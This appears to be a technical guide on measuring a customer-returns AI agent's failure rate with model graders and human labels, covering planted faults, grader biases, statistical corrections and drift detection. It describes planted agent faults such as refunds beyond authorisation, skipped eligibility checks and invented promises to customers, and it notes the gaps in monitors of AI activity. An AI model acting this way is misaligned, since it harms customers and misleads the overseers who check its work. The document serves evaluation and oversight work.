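| Planted fault | Reply changes? | Flagged by the rules | Flagged by a model that reads only the reply | Flagged by a model that checks every step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Looks up the order again instead of the policy | No | 0% | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Looks up the policy for an invented item number | No | 100% | 34% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
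| Refunds without the eligibility check | No | 100% | 74% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Refunds more than the authorised amount | No | 100% | 76% (0) | 100% (+1.00) |
| Stops before refunding or escalating | Yes | 100% | 100% (+0.66) | 96% (+0.96) |
| Adds an invented promise to the reply | Yes | 0% | 50% (+0.16) | 18% (+0.18) |

The model that checked every step raised no false alarms on the 100 clean runs. It did badly only on invented promises. One reply ended by telling the customer that the agent had also cancelled a subscription, but the record showed no cancellation. The grader found every step correct and passed the run with 92% confidence. The test used four invented sentences. The grader caught one of them, an apology with a voucher, in all 8 cases, but caught the other three in only 1 of 42 cases. A shop that wants a grader to compare the reply with the record should ask for that separately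 and test it with several wordings.

Grading depended on the model's instructions as well as the evidence it saw. When Mohammadi showed the model every step but asked it to judge only the reply, its paired discrimination on the four hidden faults fell from 1.00 to 0.69. Taking a majority vote over three attempts tripled the cost without a measurable improvement, because most of the missed promises were missed every time. A smaller model flagged 397 of the 400 runs, so its sensitivity was 99% but its paired discrimination was about zero.

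This test used Qwen2.5-14B and Llama 3.1 8B, which are far weaker than current models. The other figures may be different for current models, but the zeros will remain because no model can tell two runs apart if it receives the same text for both.

Planted faults may also be easier to catch than natural ones. When Mohammadi let a model handle 60 requests on its own, the rules flagged 13 of the runs, all because the agent had stopped too early. The step-checking grader flagged only 6 of these 13, although it had flagged 44 of 50 planted early stops in the same test series. In the runs it missed, the agent had looked up the order, then stopped and sent a reply that sounded like a resolution. No run with a planted fault ended this way.

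### Why other studies found good agreement

Several studies of model graders report much better results. In *ClawTrack* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a model scored each step of an agent's work for relevance to the goal, efficiency, use of information and checking of results. On a sample of 50 steps, its scores correlated at 0.91 with the average scores of three experts. *iOSWorld* (Jang, Woodside and colleagues, 2026) reports that a model grader agreed with people on 89% of 128 runs by a phone agent. In *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026), graders matched human verdicts on 76% to 91% of 931 phone runs, depending on the model and the method.

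These results don't contradict the coffee study. They compare the grader's own verdict with a person's, whereas the coffee study's figure of 0 out of 23 describes a gate that never used the grader's verdict. The studies also differ in how common failures were, what the grader was asked and what it was shown.

The share of a grader's flags that are correct depends on how common defects are. Suppose a grader correctly grades 90% of sound runs and 90% of defective ones. In the study of 931 phone runs, 47% were failures, and on such a balanced set about nine in ten of the grader's flags would be correct. If 1% of the shop's 10,000 weekly runs are defective, the same grader will catch 90 of the 100 defective runs but also flag 990 sound ones, so only about one flag in twelve will be correct. Agreement with a careful reviewer is an even poorer guide when defects are rare, because if a gate never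 flagged anything, its results would still match the reviewer's on 99% of the shop's runs.

Most graders of phone agents had to decide whether the agent had completed a stated task. *OSWorld-Pro* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested graders on more detailed questions about agents that operate desktop computers, and scored their answers from 0 to 100 against human labels. The best grader, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 94 on whether a step completed a subgoal, close to the human 98. It scored 75 on whether a step made progress, against 94 for people, and 62 on whether a subgoal was possible, against 92. The larger models tended to do worse on that last question when they reasoned more. A grader that recognises a completed refund may therefore fail to recognise when a shop's agent should have stopped and asked for help.

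ClawTrack has about 39 rubric items per task, which describe behaviour that a reader can observe. For a task about reconciling sales records, the top level for checking results requires the agent to confirm that matched and unmatched transactions add up to the total, while an agent at the bottom level presents impossible totals as correct. Experts wrote the rubrics for 40 tasks, a model wrote the rest from those examples, and people reviewed them. When four different models graded the same runs, their scores had an average correlation of 0.81, which suggests that the rubric accounted for much of the agreement. But the experts used the same rubric as the grader, so their agreement can't show whether the rubric left out an important kind of defect.

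Jang and colleagues' grader wrongly accepted 79 criteria when it read each run as a whole, and 188 when it judged each screenshot separately and credited the agent with anything that any screenshot seemed to show. In the study of 931 phone runs, showing graders 48 screenshots instead of only the last one raised their accuracy by 2 to 7 percentage points. Graders with more elaborate methods did no better overall than a simple one with enough screenshots. More evidence helps only if it is genuine, and model readers are poor at noticing altered records.

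### Biases of model graders

Two graders with similar accuracy can make opposite mistakes. In their phone study, Wang and colleagues examined the runs that at least four of five grading methods got wrong. With GPT-5-mini as the grader, 30 of these 48 runs were successes that had been rejected, often because the grader relied too heavily on the final screenshot. With Qwen2.5-VL-72B, 71 of 78 were failures that had been accepted, often because the grader missed that the agent had ignored a condition or done only part of the task. If the shop switched its grader from GPT-5-mini to Qwen2.5-VL-72B, the share of flagged runs could fall sharply without any change in the returns agent.

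The same study tested two model graders for leniency towards agents from their own model families, another concern among researchers, and found no sign of it.

Other biases appear when a grader compares two answers, as the shop might do to choose between two prompts. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) gave a small model pairs of answers in both orders. Swapping the order changed the verdict on 37% of the English pairs and 52% of the Swahili ones. The model also preferred an answer padded with repeated sentences in 7.5% of the English cases and 25% of the Hindi ones. These figures come from one old model and ten original answers per language, so they are only a warning. The shop can guard against the order effect by showing the grader each pair in both orders and counting only consistent verdicts. It should also test the grader in every language its customers use.

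### How far people agree, and what they cost

Human verdicts on a sample of runs are called reference labels, and the shop needs them to measure how accurate any other grader is. These labels also contain mistakes. When two people separately checked 80 of the coffee brand's test conversations, one flagged 15 and the other 9, with 8 in common. They agreed on 72 of the 80, or 90%.

Two people who rarely flag anything will agree most of the time by chance, so 90% agreement is less impressive than it sounds. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It is (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement), so 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance. The two people here would both flag a conversation by chance 2% of the time (15/80 × 9/80) and both pass it 72% of the time (65/80 × 71/80), which makes the chance agreement 74%. Kappa is therefore (0.90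 − 0.74) ÷ (1 − 0.74), or about 0.61.

In seven of the eight disagreements, one person found a real defect that the other overlooked. A single reviewer therefore tends to undercount defects, and a grader may look worse than it is if it flags something the reviewer missed. The shop should have someone recheck runs that only the grader flagged before counting them as false alarms.

More careful procedures produce better agreement but take a lot of time. For OSWorld-Pro, trained annotators labelled every step of 305 tasks, which took 5 to 20 hours per task and more than 5,000 hours in total. Kappa between annotator and reviewer ranged from 0.85 to 0.99, depending on the question. At first the reviewers only commented on the annotators' work, but they found it hard to give comprehensive feedback that way, so Wang and colleagues had each reviewer label the task independently before seeing the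 annotator's labels. By comparison, the most expensive model grader in their tests cost about $250 for the whole set.

A return takes much less time to review than a desktop task with hundreds of steps. If a reviewer needs five minutes per run, reading all 10,000 of the shop's weekly runs would take about 833 hours, a week's work for 21 full-time employees. Having two people read the same 200 runs would take about 33 hours in total. So the shop will have to limit human review to samples, disputed cases and runs that other graders have flagged.

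### Building a grader and connecting it to the gate

No study has tested the following procedure as a whole, but each step addresses a failure that one of these studies found.

1. **Divide up the specification.** Code should check everything that it can decide, including the 30-day count and the order of the identity check and the payment. The model grader gets the questions that require reading, such as whether the reply promises something that the record doesn't support. Disputed damage and exceptions go to people.

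2. **Write the rubric from real defects.** Someone should read perhaps 100 runs before writing it and make sure that every defect found has a category. The rubric also needs a category for "other problem", which sends the run to a person, so that a cart error doesn't end up under brand voice. Narrow questions work better than broad ones. For the coat, the grader could have to quote the purchase date from the order record, count the days and then answer "within 30 days", "too late" or "can't tell".

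3. **Collect reference labels.** Two people label the same sample without seeing each other's verdicts or the grader's. They then discuss their disagreements, and if the cause is an unclear rule, they rewrite the rule.

4. **Plant faults in sound runs.** To imitate the coat, the shop can take a correct refund for a purchase on 3 April and change the date in the order record from 03/04/2026 to 04/03/2026. The agent's count of 17 days and its reply stay the same but are now wrong. Other copies could contain a skipped identity check, a refund to the wrong card or an invented promise in several different wordings. The shop should add defects from real runs as it finds them, since planted ones can be too easy.

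5. **Grade the faulty copies and their originals.** The shop should calculate sensitivity and paired discrimination for each kind of fault. If discrimination is near zero because the fault doesn't appear in what the grader reads, the grader needs more evidence. If the evidence is there, the shop should reword the question or move the check into code. It also needs plenty of sound runs. Mohammadi's step-checking grader raised no false alarms on 100 clean runs, but the true rate could still be as high as 3.6%, or about 360 false alarms per 10,000 sound runs. Ruling out a rate above 1% would take about 370 clean runs without a false alarm.

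6. **Decide what each verdict triggers.** A failed identity check or 30-day count should block the payment. If the model grader flags a possible disclosure of another customer's data, someone should look at it the same day, whereas a clumsy reply can wait for a weekly review. The number of flags has to match the staff available, because 360 flags a week would take 30 hours to check at five minutes each.

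7. **Test the connection itself.** The shop should send a run with a known defect through a test copy of the whole system and confirm that the gate blocks it or that the right person receives an alarm. The coffee brand's gate would have failed this test on the first attempt.

8. **Repeat the tests whenever the grader changes.** This includes changes to the software that runs the model. When Mohammadi repeated the reply-only test two months later with the same model and prompt on a newer version of that software, the number of flagged clean runs fell from 33 to 23 out of 100.

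## Estimating the true failure rate

Once the grader works, the shop can run it on all 10,000 returns from a week. Suppose it flags 600. The true defect rate may differ from 6%, because some flags will be false alarms and the grader will have missed some defective runs. To estimate the true rate, the shop needs people to judge a sample of runs, and the estimate depends heavily on how the shop picks that sample.

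### Choosing the runs to review

In a simple random sample, every run has the same chance of selection. If people read 400 runs sampled this way and find 28 defective, the estimated failure rate is 7%. A different 400 would give a slightly different figure, so the shop should report a 95% confidence interval with the estimate. The method used to calculate this range captures the true rate in about 95 of 100 samples. The usual formula, the estimate plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, works badly when defects are few. For 2 defects in 100 runs, it gives −0.7% to 4.7%. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, compared many methods in simulations and recommends the Wilson interval for proportions like this. It gives 0.6% to 7.0% for 2 in 100, and 4.9% to 9.9% for 28 in 400.

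If the sample contains no defects, the rule of three puts the upper limit on the true rate at 3 divided by the number of runs. With a true rate of θ, the chance of finding no defects in n runs is (1 − θ)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives θ ≈ 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. A hundred reviewed runs without a defect are therefore compatible with a rate of about 3%, or 300 defective runs a week. (The 3.6% given earlier for Mohammadi's 100 clean runs comes from a stricter limit, which sets the chance to 2.5% instead of 5%.) To show that the agent discloses customers' data in fewer than 0.1% of runs, people would have to read 3,000 runs without finding a disclosure, which takes 250 hours at five minutes each.

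Many operators have people read only what a grader has flagged. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) reports that Anthropic's monitors flag roughly 100,000 transcripts of AI activity a week, and people review about 50 of them. If those 50 are picked at random, they give a rough idea of how many flags are justified. They don't show what the monitors missed, so operators can't use them to estimate the overall failure rate.

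The shop can still review a larger share of flagged or high-stakes runs if it also reviews some of the rest and weights the results. It divides the week's runs into groups, reviews a random sample from each group, and weights each reviewed run by the number of runs in its group divided by the number reviewed.

| Group | Runs | Reviewed | Weight | Found defective | Estimated defective |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
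| Flagged | 600 | 60 | 10 | 41 | 410 |
| Not flagged, over $150 | 400 | 100 | 4 | 5 | 20 |
| Not flagged, all others | 9,000 | 240 | 37.5 | 7 | 262.5 |
| Total | 10,000 | 400 | | 53 | 692.5 |

The weighted estimate is 6.9%. Without the weights, the shop would report 53 out of 400, or 13%. The estimate is sensitive to the last group, where one more defect would raise it by almost 0.4 percentage points. Even so, the standard error is about 1.0 point, compared with 1.3 for a simple random sample of the same size.

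*Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) audited models that recommend films, toys and local businesses and sometimes suggest items that aren't in the catalogue. Of the 201 recommendations that a person checked, 36% were outside the catalogue. But the sample over-represented recommendations that a grader had rejected, and reweighting to correct for this lowered the estimate to 21%.

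*Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges* (Kim, 2026) describes the general design as two-stage sampling, in which the grader rates every run and people rate a subsample. Because the operator sets each run's chance of selection, it knows the right weights even if the grader is poor.

### Correcting the grader's count

Another approach is to correct the count of 600 flags for the grader's known error rates. Rogan and Gladen published the formula in 1978 for medical screening tests, and *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) applies it to model graders.

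Let θ be the true share of defective runs, Se the grader's sensitivity and Sp its specificity. The grader flags a share Se of the defective runs and a share 1 − Sp of the sound ones, so the total share it flags is

p = θ × Se + (1 − θ) × (1 − Sp).

Solving for θ gives the Rogan-Gladen correction:

θ = (p + Sp − 1) ÷ (Se + Sp − 1).

With 6% of runs flagged, a sensitivity of 0.60 and a specificity of 0.98, the estimated true failure rate is (0.06 + 0.98 − 1) ÷ (0.60 + 0.98 − 1) = 0.04 ÷ 0.58, or 6.9%. Of 10,000 runs, about 690 were defective. The grader flagged 414 of them and missed 276, and its other 186 flags were false alarms.

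The estimate depends heavily on specificity. If specificity were 0.95, the estimate would be 0.01 ÷ 0.55, or 1.8%, because false alarms alone would account for nearly 5% of runs. A fall in sensitivity from 0.60 to 0.50 would matter much less, raising the estimate from 6.9% to 8.3%. When defects are rare, almost all runs are sound and the grader could wrongly flag any of them, so a small error in specificity affects thousands of runs.

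The formula treats "defective" as the positive class. Lee and colleagues use "correct" instead, so their "sensitivity" is the share of correct answers that the grader accepts, which is the shop's specificity. Mixing the two conventions can produce a believable wrong answer. If a grader with a sensitivity of 0.90 and a specificity of 0.95 flags 10% of runs, the true rate is 5.9%, but the formula gives zero if the two values are swapped.

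### How uncertain the corrected figure is

The shop has to estimate sensitivity and specificity from reference labels. At a defect rate of 6.9%, a random sample of 400 labelled runs contains about 28 defective runs and 372 sound ones. The standard error of the sensitivity is √(0.6 × 0.4 ÷ 28), or about 0.09, so if the measured sensitivity is 0.60, the true value could easily be 0.45 or 0.75. The specificity has a standard error of only 0.007, but it contributes about as much to the uncertainty of the final estimate because it applies to so many more runs.

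Lee and colleagues give the variance of the corrected rate. In the shop's terms it is

[p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² × Sp(1 − Sp)/m₀ + θ² × Se(1 − Se)/m₁] ÷ (Se + Sp − 1)²,

where n is the number of runs the grader read, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of sound and defective runs among the reference labels. For the shop, the standard error comes to about 1.7 percentage points and the 95% interval runs from roughly 3.6% to 10.1%.

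That is worse than ignoring the grader and counting the defective runs among the shop's 400 random labels, which would give a standard error of 1.3 points. Lee and colleagues derived a formula for when the correction beats a plain human count. At a defect rate of 6.9%, a grader would need a sensitivity and specificity of about 95% each. The team measured seven graders on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers, and none was accurate enough for the correction to help. GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough on AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark.

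### Spending labels better

The correction would be more precise if the reference labels included more defective runs. Lee and colleagues propose labelling a small pilot set to work out the best split between defective and sound runs. Under their rule, the shop would have about 89 defective runs and 311 sound ones, which would cut the standard error from 1.7 to 1.5 points.

At the shop's defect rate, people would have to read about 1,300 random runs to find 89 defective ones. Taking them from the flagged runs would be quicker, but the measured sensitivity would be 100% because the grader flagged all of them. Planted faults avoid this problem but may be easier to catch than natural ones. The weighted sample in the table is a better source. It gives an estimate of 692.5 defective runs, of which the grader flagged 410, so the estimated sensitivity is 0.59.

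Additional labels are most useful on unflagged runs with a known risk, such as returns with ambiguous dates. Defects found there help show what the grader misses, and reviewers will find more of them per hour than they would across all unflagged runs.

Kim's calculations suggest that the exact split of human review between groups makes only a modest difference. In one example, the grader reads 1,000 items in two groups of 500. Its ratings predict human ratings well in one group (a squared correlation of 0.8) and poorly in the other (0.3). To match the precision of 200 human ratings without a grader, people need to rate at least 33 items in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. Kim compares this with a lopsided design that needs 195, but by the same formula, reviewing both groups at an equal rate would need only about 101. The largest saving Kim reports over an equal rate is 12.9%.

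### Prediction-powered inference

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) starts from the human labels and uses the grader to sharpen them. People label a random sample, the grader rates everything, and the sample shows how far the grader's count is off on average. Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, write the estimate as

θ = p − (p′ − y′),

where p is the share the grader flags among the unlabelled runs, p′ is the share it flags in the labelled sample, and y′ is the share that people found defective there.

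Suppose people find defects in 28 of the 400 sampled runs (7.0%), and the grader flags 22 of the same 400 (5.5%). The grader's rate in the sample is therefore 1.5 percentage points too low. It flags 6.0% of the other 9,600 runs, so the PPI estimate is 6.0% plus 1.5 points, or 7.5%.

A refinement called PPI++ adjusts how much weight the grader gets. It computes y′ + λ(p − p′) and chooses the λ that minimizes the standard error. For the shop's grader, λ is about 0.63, so the estimate is 7.0 + 0.63 × 0.5, or 7.3%. The estimate rises above the human count because the sample happened to contain slightly fewer flagged runs than the rest of the week, and so probably slightly fewer defective ones. If the grader's verdicts are worthless, λ falls to zero and the estimate equals the human count.

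By Chen and colleagues' formulas, 400 random labels would give the shop these results:

| Method | Standard error | 95% margin |
|---|---|---|
| Rogan-Gladen correction | 1.7 points | ±3.3 points |
| Human labels alone | 1.3 points | ±2.5 points |
| PPI | 1.1 points | ±2.2 points |
| PPI++ | 1.0 points | ±2.0 points |

PPI++ does about as well here as the weighted sample because both use the grader's flags. The shop would need about 630 human labels to get the same precision without the grader. Arawjo gives this effective number of labels as m ÷ [1 − ρ²(1 − m/N)] for m labels among N runs, where ρ² is the squared correlation between the grader's verdicts and human verdicts. In Arawjo's simulations, a grader became worthwhile at a ρ² of about 0.4, where each human label was as informative as roughly 1.5 labels without a grader, and there was no reliable gain below 0.2.

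The shop's grader has a ρ² of 0.38, just short of that mark. But ρ² depends on the defect rate as well as the grader. If the agent improved until only 1% of runs were defective, the same grader's ρ² would fall to 0.13, and 400 labels with the grader would be equivalent to only about 460 without it. Even a grader with 90% sensitivity and specificity would have a ρ² of only 0.07 at that rate. A grader therefore improves the estimate least when the agent is good, although its flags may still help reviewers find individual defects.

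### When each method wins

If people label a random sample of the runs whose failure rate the shop wants to estimate, PPI++ is the best of these methods. Chen and colleagues proved that with large samples PPI is always more precise than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the grader is perfect, and that for yes-or-no verdicts no standard method beats PPI++. They also tested the methods on three pairs of models from Chatbot Arena, with 414 to 494 human votes per pair, treating only 10% of the votes as known. The 90% intervals from PPI++ averaged 27 to 30 points wide, while those from the Rogan-Gladen correction averaged 76 to 96 points, which is close to useless. The intervals for the grader's uncorrected score were narrow, but in some cases they never contained the true value.

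The Rogan-Gladen correction has an advantage over PPI when the labels come from a different mix of runs. Suppose the shop reuses labels from a month when 6.9% of runs were defective, and the true rate has since fallen to 2%. With unchanged sensitivity and specificity, the grader now flags 3.2% of runs. PPI adds the grader's undercount from the old month, 0.9 points, to get 4.1%. The Rogan-Gladen correction gives the correct rate, 2%. Lee and colleagues found the same pattern in simulations. But the correction requires sensitivity to stay the same, and it may not if the kinds of defect change, because a grader can be much better at catching some kinds than others.

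When there are very few labels, a little bias may be worth accepting. *Robust LLM Evaluation with Boundedly Bad Judges* (Shen, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) estimates the failure rate and the grader's error rates together, but allows the error rates to vary only within ranges that the labelled data make plausible. This reduced the mean squared error by up to about 9%. A version that groups the runs by the grader's confidence and estimates each group separately reduced it by up to about 30% compared with the best alternative. The gains were largest when the fewest labels were available.

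### Where the estimates break down

**A grader barely better than chance.** The denominator of the Rogan-Gladen correction, Se + Sp − 1, is known as Youden's J. It is 1 for a perfect grader and 0 for one that flags defective and sound runs at the same rate. Dividing by J magnifies every error in the formula's inputs. A one-point error in specificity moves the estimate by about 1.6 points at the shop's J of 0.58, and by more than 9 points at a J of 0.1. In Chen and colleagues' simulations with a J of 0.2, Rogan-Gladen intervals were about ten times as wide as those from PPI++. PPI++ doesn't magnify errors in this way, but it gains little from a grader that provides little information. *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?* (2026) found only a marginal improvement from PPI++ when a model's preferences were weakly correlated with people's.

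The coffee brand's gate passed all 100 conversations, so its sensitivity was 0, its specificity 1 and its J 0. The Rogan-Gladen correction is therefore zero divided by zero, and PPI and PPI++ use only the human count. In a milder case, the correction gives a negative defect rate because the grader flags fewer runs than its assumed false-alarm rate alone would produce. With a specificity of 0.95 and 4% of runs flagged, for example, the estimate is −1.8%. Rounding this up to zero would hide a sign that either the specificity is wrong or there are too few labels.

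Estimates can be unreliable when the sample has too few labels of one class. Ravikumar's sample contained only three film recommendations from outside the catalogue, and the Rogan-Gladen correction gave three of the four models a negative rate of invented films. In Jarmak's example, a random sample of 100 runs contains two defective ones, so missing one of them changes the measured sensitivity by 50 percentage points.

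Arawjo recommends at least 30 human labels and gives no results below 15, but these minimums are much too low for rare defects. At a 1% defect rate, a random sample of 30 runs will include no defective ones about three times in four. The grader may then match every human label, and PPI will treat it as perfect. In that case, Arawjo suggests adding two imaginary labels, one false alarm and one miss, and disclosing them.

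Failures with a common cause can make the estimate much less precise if the shop's reviewers read 40 runs from each of ten randomly chosen hours. A fault in the order system could spoil most of the runs in one hour and none in the others. With a correlation of only 0.05 between runs in the same hour, the 400 runs would be about as informative as 136 independent ones. The usual remedy is to treat each hour as the unit when computing the interval. Drawing the 400 runs individually from the whole week avoids the problem for that week's estimate.

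Reviewers can also create dependence. A reviewer who finds a misread date will sensibly want to look for more, but the extra runs they check shouldn't go into the sample. *Prediction-Powered LLM Ranking with Adaptively Collected Human Feedback* (2026) notes that most work on prediction-powered inference assumes that earlier results don't influence which items people label next, although some recent methods allow it.

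If the shop changes its grader, it can keep the human labels as long as it applies the new grader to the same runs. But it can't use the same labels both to improve the grader and to measure it. Arawjo warns that even informal adjustments, such as rewording the rubric after looking at disagreements, make the grader look more accurate than it is. The shop should therefore split its labels at random into one set for tuning and another for estimation.

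A change to the agent is more dangerous, because the grader may make different errors with the new model. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) gives an example from a set of biology questions on which Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B. When the evaluator assumed the grader's errors were the same for both models and used one set of labels, the Rogan-Gladen correction put Gemma 33 points behind with one grader and 22 points behind with another. Both 95% intervals excluded the true difference. PPI++ with separate labels for each model correctly put Gemma ahead but overestimated its lead at 13 to 15 points.

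Fiedler recommends comparing J for the two models before sharing labels between them. In biology this check gave a clear warning, since one grader's J was 0.09 for Gemma's answers and 0.38 for Qwen's. But on mathematics questions, where the models were nearly tied, the check showed no significant difference in J, and the correction still put Gemma 6 to 9 points behind, again with intervals that excluded the true value. Labeling a fresh random sample is safest after a new model or a major prompt change.

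Labels can become outdated even when there has been no known change. Zhang and Esposito (2026), in *Reliability of AI Agents*, studied an agent that conducts job interviews and estimated that an evaluation lost most of its value after about five weeks, though they call the figure imprecise. They also found that two reviewers who scored the same batches differed by 0.79 standard deviations. None of the methods here corrects for reviewer error, because they all treat the human verdict as correct. If the shop's reviewers miss one defect in five and raise no false alarms, an otherwise perfect estimate will be a fifth too low.

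## Detecting a change in quality

Suppose the shop's estimated defect rate stays near 7% for months and then rises to 10% one week. The agent may have become worse, but it's also possible that customers started sending harder cases, the grader changed, or that week's sample contained more defects than usual by chance. A wrong guess could lead the shop to undo a harmless update or leave a bad one in place.

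Drift is a change over time in an agent's inputs, behaviour or quality. It can begin in many parts of a deployed system, including the users' requests, the model, the retrieval system, the tools and the refusal policy (*Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models*, 2026).

### Telling the causes apart

Three checks together can separate most of these causes. The shop can rerun a regression set, a fixed collection of tasks with known right answers. It can have people label a random sample of the week's live runs. It can also have the current grader judge a fixed set of old runs again and compare the verdicts with their existing human labels.

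| Cause | Regression set, scored by code | Live sample, labelled by people | Old runs, graded again |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customers send different cases | Steady | Changes | Steady |
| New model, prompt, tool or setting | Changes | Changes | Steady |
| Context builds up in long conversations | Changes only if the set includes long conversations | Changes, mainly in long runs | Steady |
| The grader changes | Steady | Steady | Changes |

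The regression set reveals a change only if its tasks resemble the cases that go wrong. If it replays order lookups saved before the date format changed on 14 April, the agent still reads "4 March 2026" and passes every task, while it misreads dates in live runs. The tasks therefore have to run against the current tools, in a test copy that can't pay anyone.

An agent can pass a test once and fail it the next time by chance, with no change to the system (*Towards Risk-free AI Agent Deployment*, 2026). If an agent has an 80% chance of success on each of 100 tasks, about 16 tasks will switch from pass to fail between two runs of the unchanged agent (100 × 0.8 × 0.2), and about 16 will switch from fail to pass. Sixteen newly failing tasks are therefore not evidence that the agent has got worse. If 30 tasks switched to fail and only 10 to pass, chance would be an unlikely explanation (p ≈ 0.002).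 *AgentAssay* (2026) therefore defines a regression as a statistically significant drop in quality.

The shop may not know that its model has changed. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (2025) describes hourly checks of 189 endpoints, the addresses at which providers serve their models. Over more than four months, the checks found 37 suspected changes at 29 endpoints. The method tracks the probabilities a model assigns to a single token of output. Many providers don't reveal these, so *Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (2026) instead compares a model's answers to a fixed set of ordinary prompts. Neither method shows whether the model got worse. According to *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (2026), even tiny changes to a model can dramatically alter its output distribution. The shop should rerun the regression set when either method flags a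 possible change. *Silent Updates* (2026) adds that an unannounced change weakens a provider's published evaluations, because customers may no longer be receiving the model that evaluators tested.

An agent can also get worse within a single conversation. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) tested how well three models kept track of budgets, stock and similar records over 100 turns. With the full conversation in the prompt, accuracy fell from about 60% in the first five turns to about 10% after turn 20, and it fell even when the questions didn't get harder. When a program replaced the conversation with a correct summary of the current records, accuracy after turn 20 was 65–71%. The models were old and fairly weak (GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3 70B and Gemma 3 12B), and a newer one, Gemma 4 31B, was left out because the questions were too easy for it, so current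 agents may stay accurate for much longer. The shop can check for this problem by comparing defect rates in short and long conversations, or by giving the agent the same request again in a new conversation.

### When the grader changes

*Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) turned the third check into a continuous monitor. At every fifth position in the stream, the current grader scored one of 200 old human-labelled items. The items and labels never change, so only a change in the grader can alter the gap between its scores and the labels.

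Li tested the monitor on streams assembled from two existing data sets. When a newer model replaced the grader, the monitor attributed the change to the grader in all 60 runs on one data set and in 50 of 60 on the other, and never attributed it to the product. A stricter scoring prompt was a harder test because it made the product look worse, but the monitor still attributed the change correctly in 110 of 120 runs on the first data set and in every run on the second. The monitor does need enough old items. With 50, regraded a quarter as often, it wrongly attributed 48 of 60 artificial changes in the grader to the product.

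A fixed set of old runs can't show that a grader grades new kinds of case badly. *PromptOps* (2026) notes that a grader's results can stop matching people's judgments because the cases change, even if its model and prompt stay the same. If the shop begins selling furniture, the old coat returns won't show that the grader misjudges delivery damage.

Detecting a change in an LLM grader's quality requires fresh labels. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a live system where a panel of people relabels about 300 items a week, with extra weight on new products. The operators compare the grader and each rater with the panel's majority verdict. They retune the grader's rubric if its rate of agreement with the majority is more than two standard deviations of the raters' scores below the raters' average. A person reviews the new rubric before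 it goes live, and the operators keep the old one in case they need to revert.

### Claude Code in March and April 2026

In March 2026, Anthropic began investigating complaints that its coding agent, Claude Code, had become worse. In *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports*, the company traced the complaints to three changes, all in the harness and its settings. As Willison (2026) remarked, the models themselves were not the cause.

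| Began | Change | Effect | Ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 March | Default reasoning effort went from high to medium, because long thinking made the interface seem frozen | The agent thought less before acting | 7 April |
| 26 March | The harness was meant to clear old reasoning once when a user resumed a session after more than an hour; a bug made it do so at every later turn | The agent forgot why it had made earlier choices | 10 April |
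| 16 April | The prompt asked for at most 25 words between tool calls and, for most tasks, 100 in the final reply | The quality of its code fell | 20 April |

The changes affected different users at different times, so together they looked like a broad but inconsistent decline. At first, Anthropic found it hard to tell the complaints from normal variation in feedback, and neither its tests nor use by its staff reproduced the problems.

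Each change reached users for a different reason. Anthropic knew from tests that medium effort made the agent slightly less intelligent, but misjudged how much users would mind. The bug went unnoticed in code reviews by people and machines, several kinds of automated test and everyday use by staff. It appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, and two unrelated experiments made it harder to reproduce. Finding the cause took more than a week.

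Anthropic tested the prompt change for several weeks and saw no drop in any of the chosen evaluations. During the later investigation, it ran a wider range of tests and took out individual lines of the prompt to see what difference each one made. On one test, Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7 had each lost 3%.

Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use exactly the same build as the public. It also promised to run a broad set of evaluations for each model on every change to the system prompt, and to apply changes meant for one model only to that model. Changes that might reduce intelligence would also get a soak period (a trial before wider release) and a gradual rollout. These measures suit the second and third failures well. The first was a decision about how much quality to give up for speed, and more tests would have helped only if they had measured what users value.

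### What the outside analysis could establish

Before Anthropic published its account, benvanik (2026) posted *Extended Thinking Is Load-Bearing for Senior Engineering Workflows*, an analysis that Claude wrote from one user's logs. It covered 6,852 session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* credits the audit to Stella Laurenzo. InfoQ says the symptoms in the audit closely match Anthropic's three causes, but that Anthropic's account doesn't verify every claim in it.

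The agent read 6.6 files per edit up to 12 February and 2.0 after 8 March. The share of edits to files it hadn't recently read rose from 6% to 34%. With so many tool calls, chance can't explain these differences, so the analysis shows that the agent's behaviour in these projects changed.

The cause is much less clear. The logs end on 1 April, so they cover only the first week of the caching bug and none of the prompt change. Reads per edit had already fallen to 2.8 in the week of 16 February, before the first change on Anthropic's list. Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team (bcherny on Hacker News) mentioned an earlier change that might have contributed. On 9 February, the newly released Opus 4.6 began setting the length of its own thinking.

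The analysis attributed the drop in quality to reduced thinking and noted that complaints began as the agent's reasoning disappeared from the logs. Cherny replied that this change hid the reasoning from users without reducing it. The user's workload had also changed, from one to three sessions at a time in February to between five and more than ten, across ten projects, in early March. The user stopped running sessions side by side after 8 March.

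The count of phrases such as "should I continue?" is also weaker evidence than it looks. A script that caught these phrases fired 173 times after 8 March and never before, but the user had added each phrase after seeing the agent use it, so the script was bound to find more of them in the later period.

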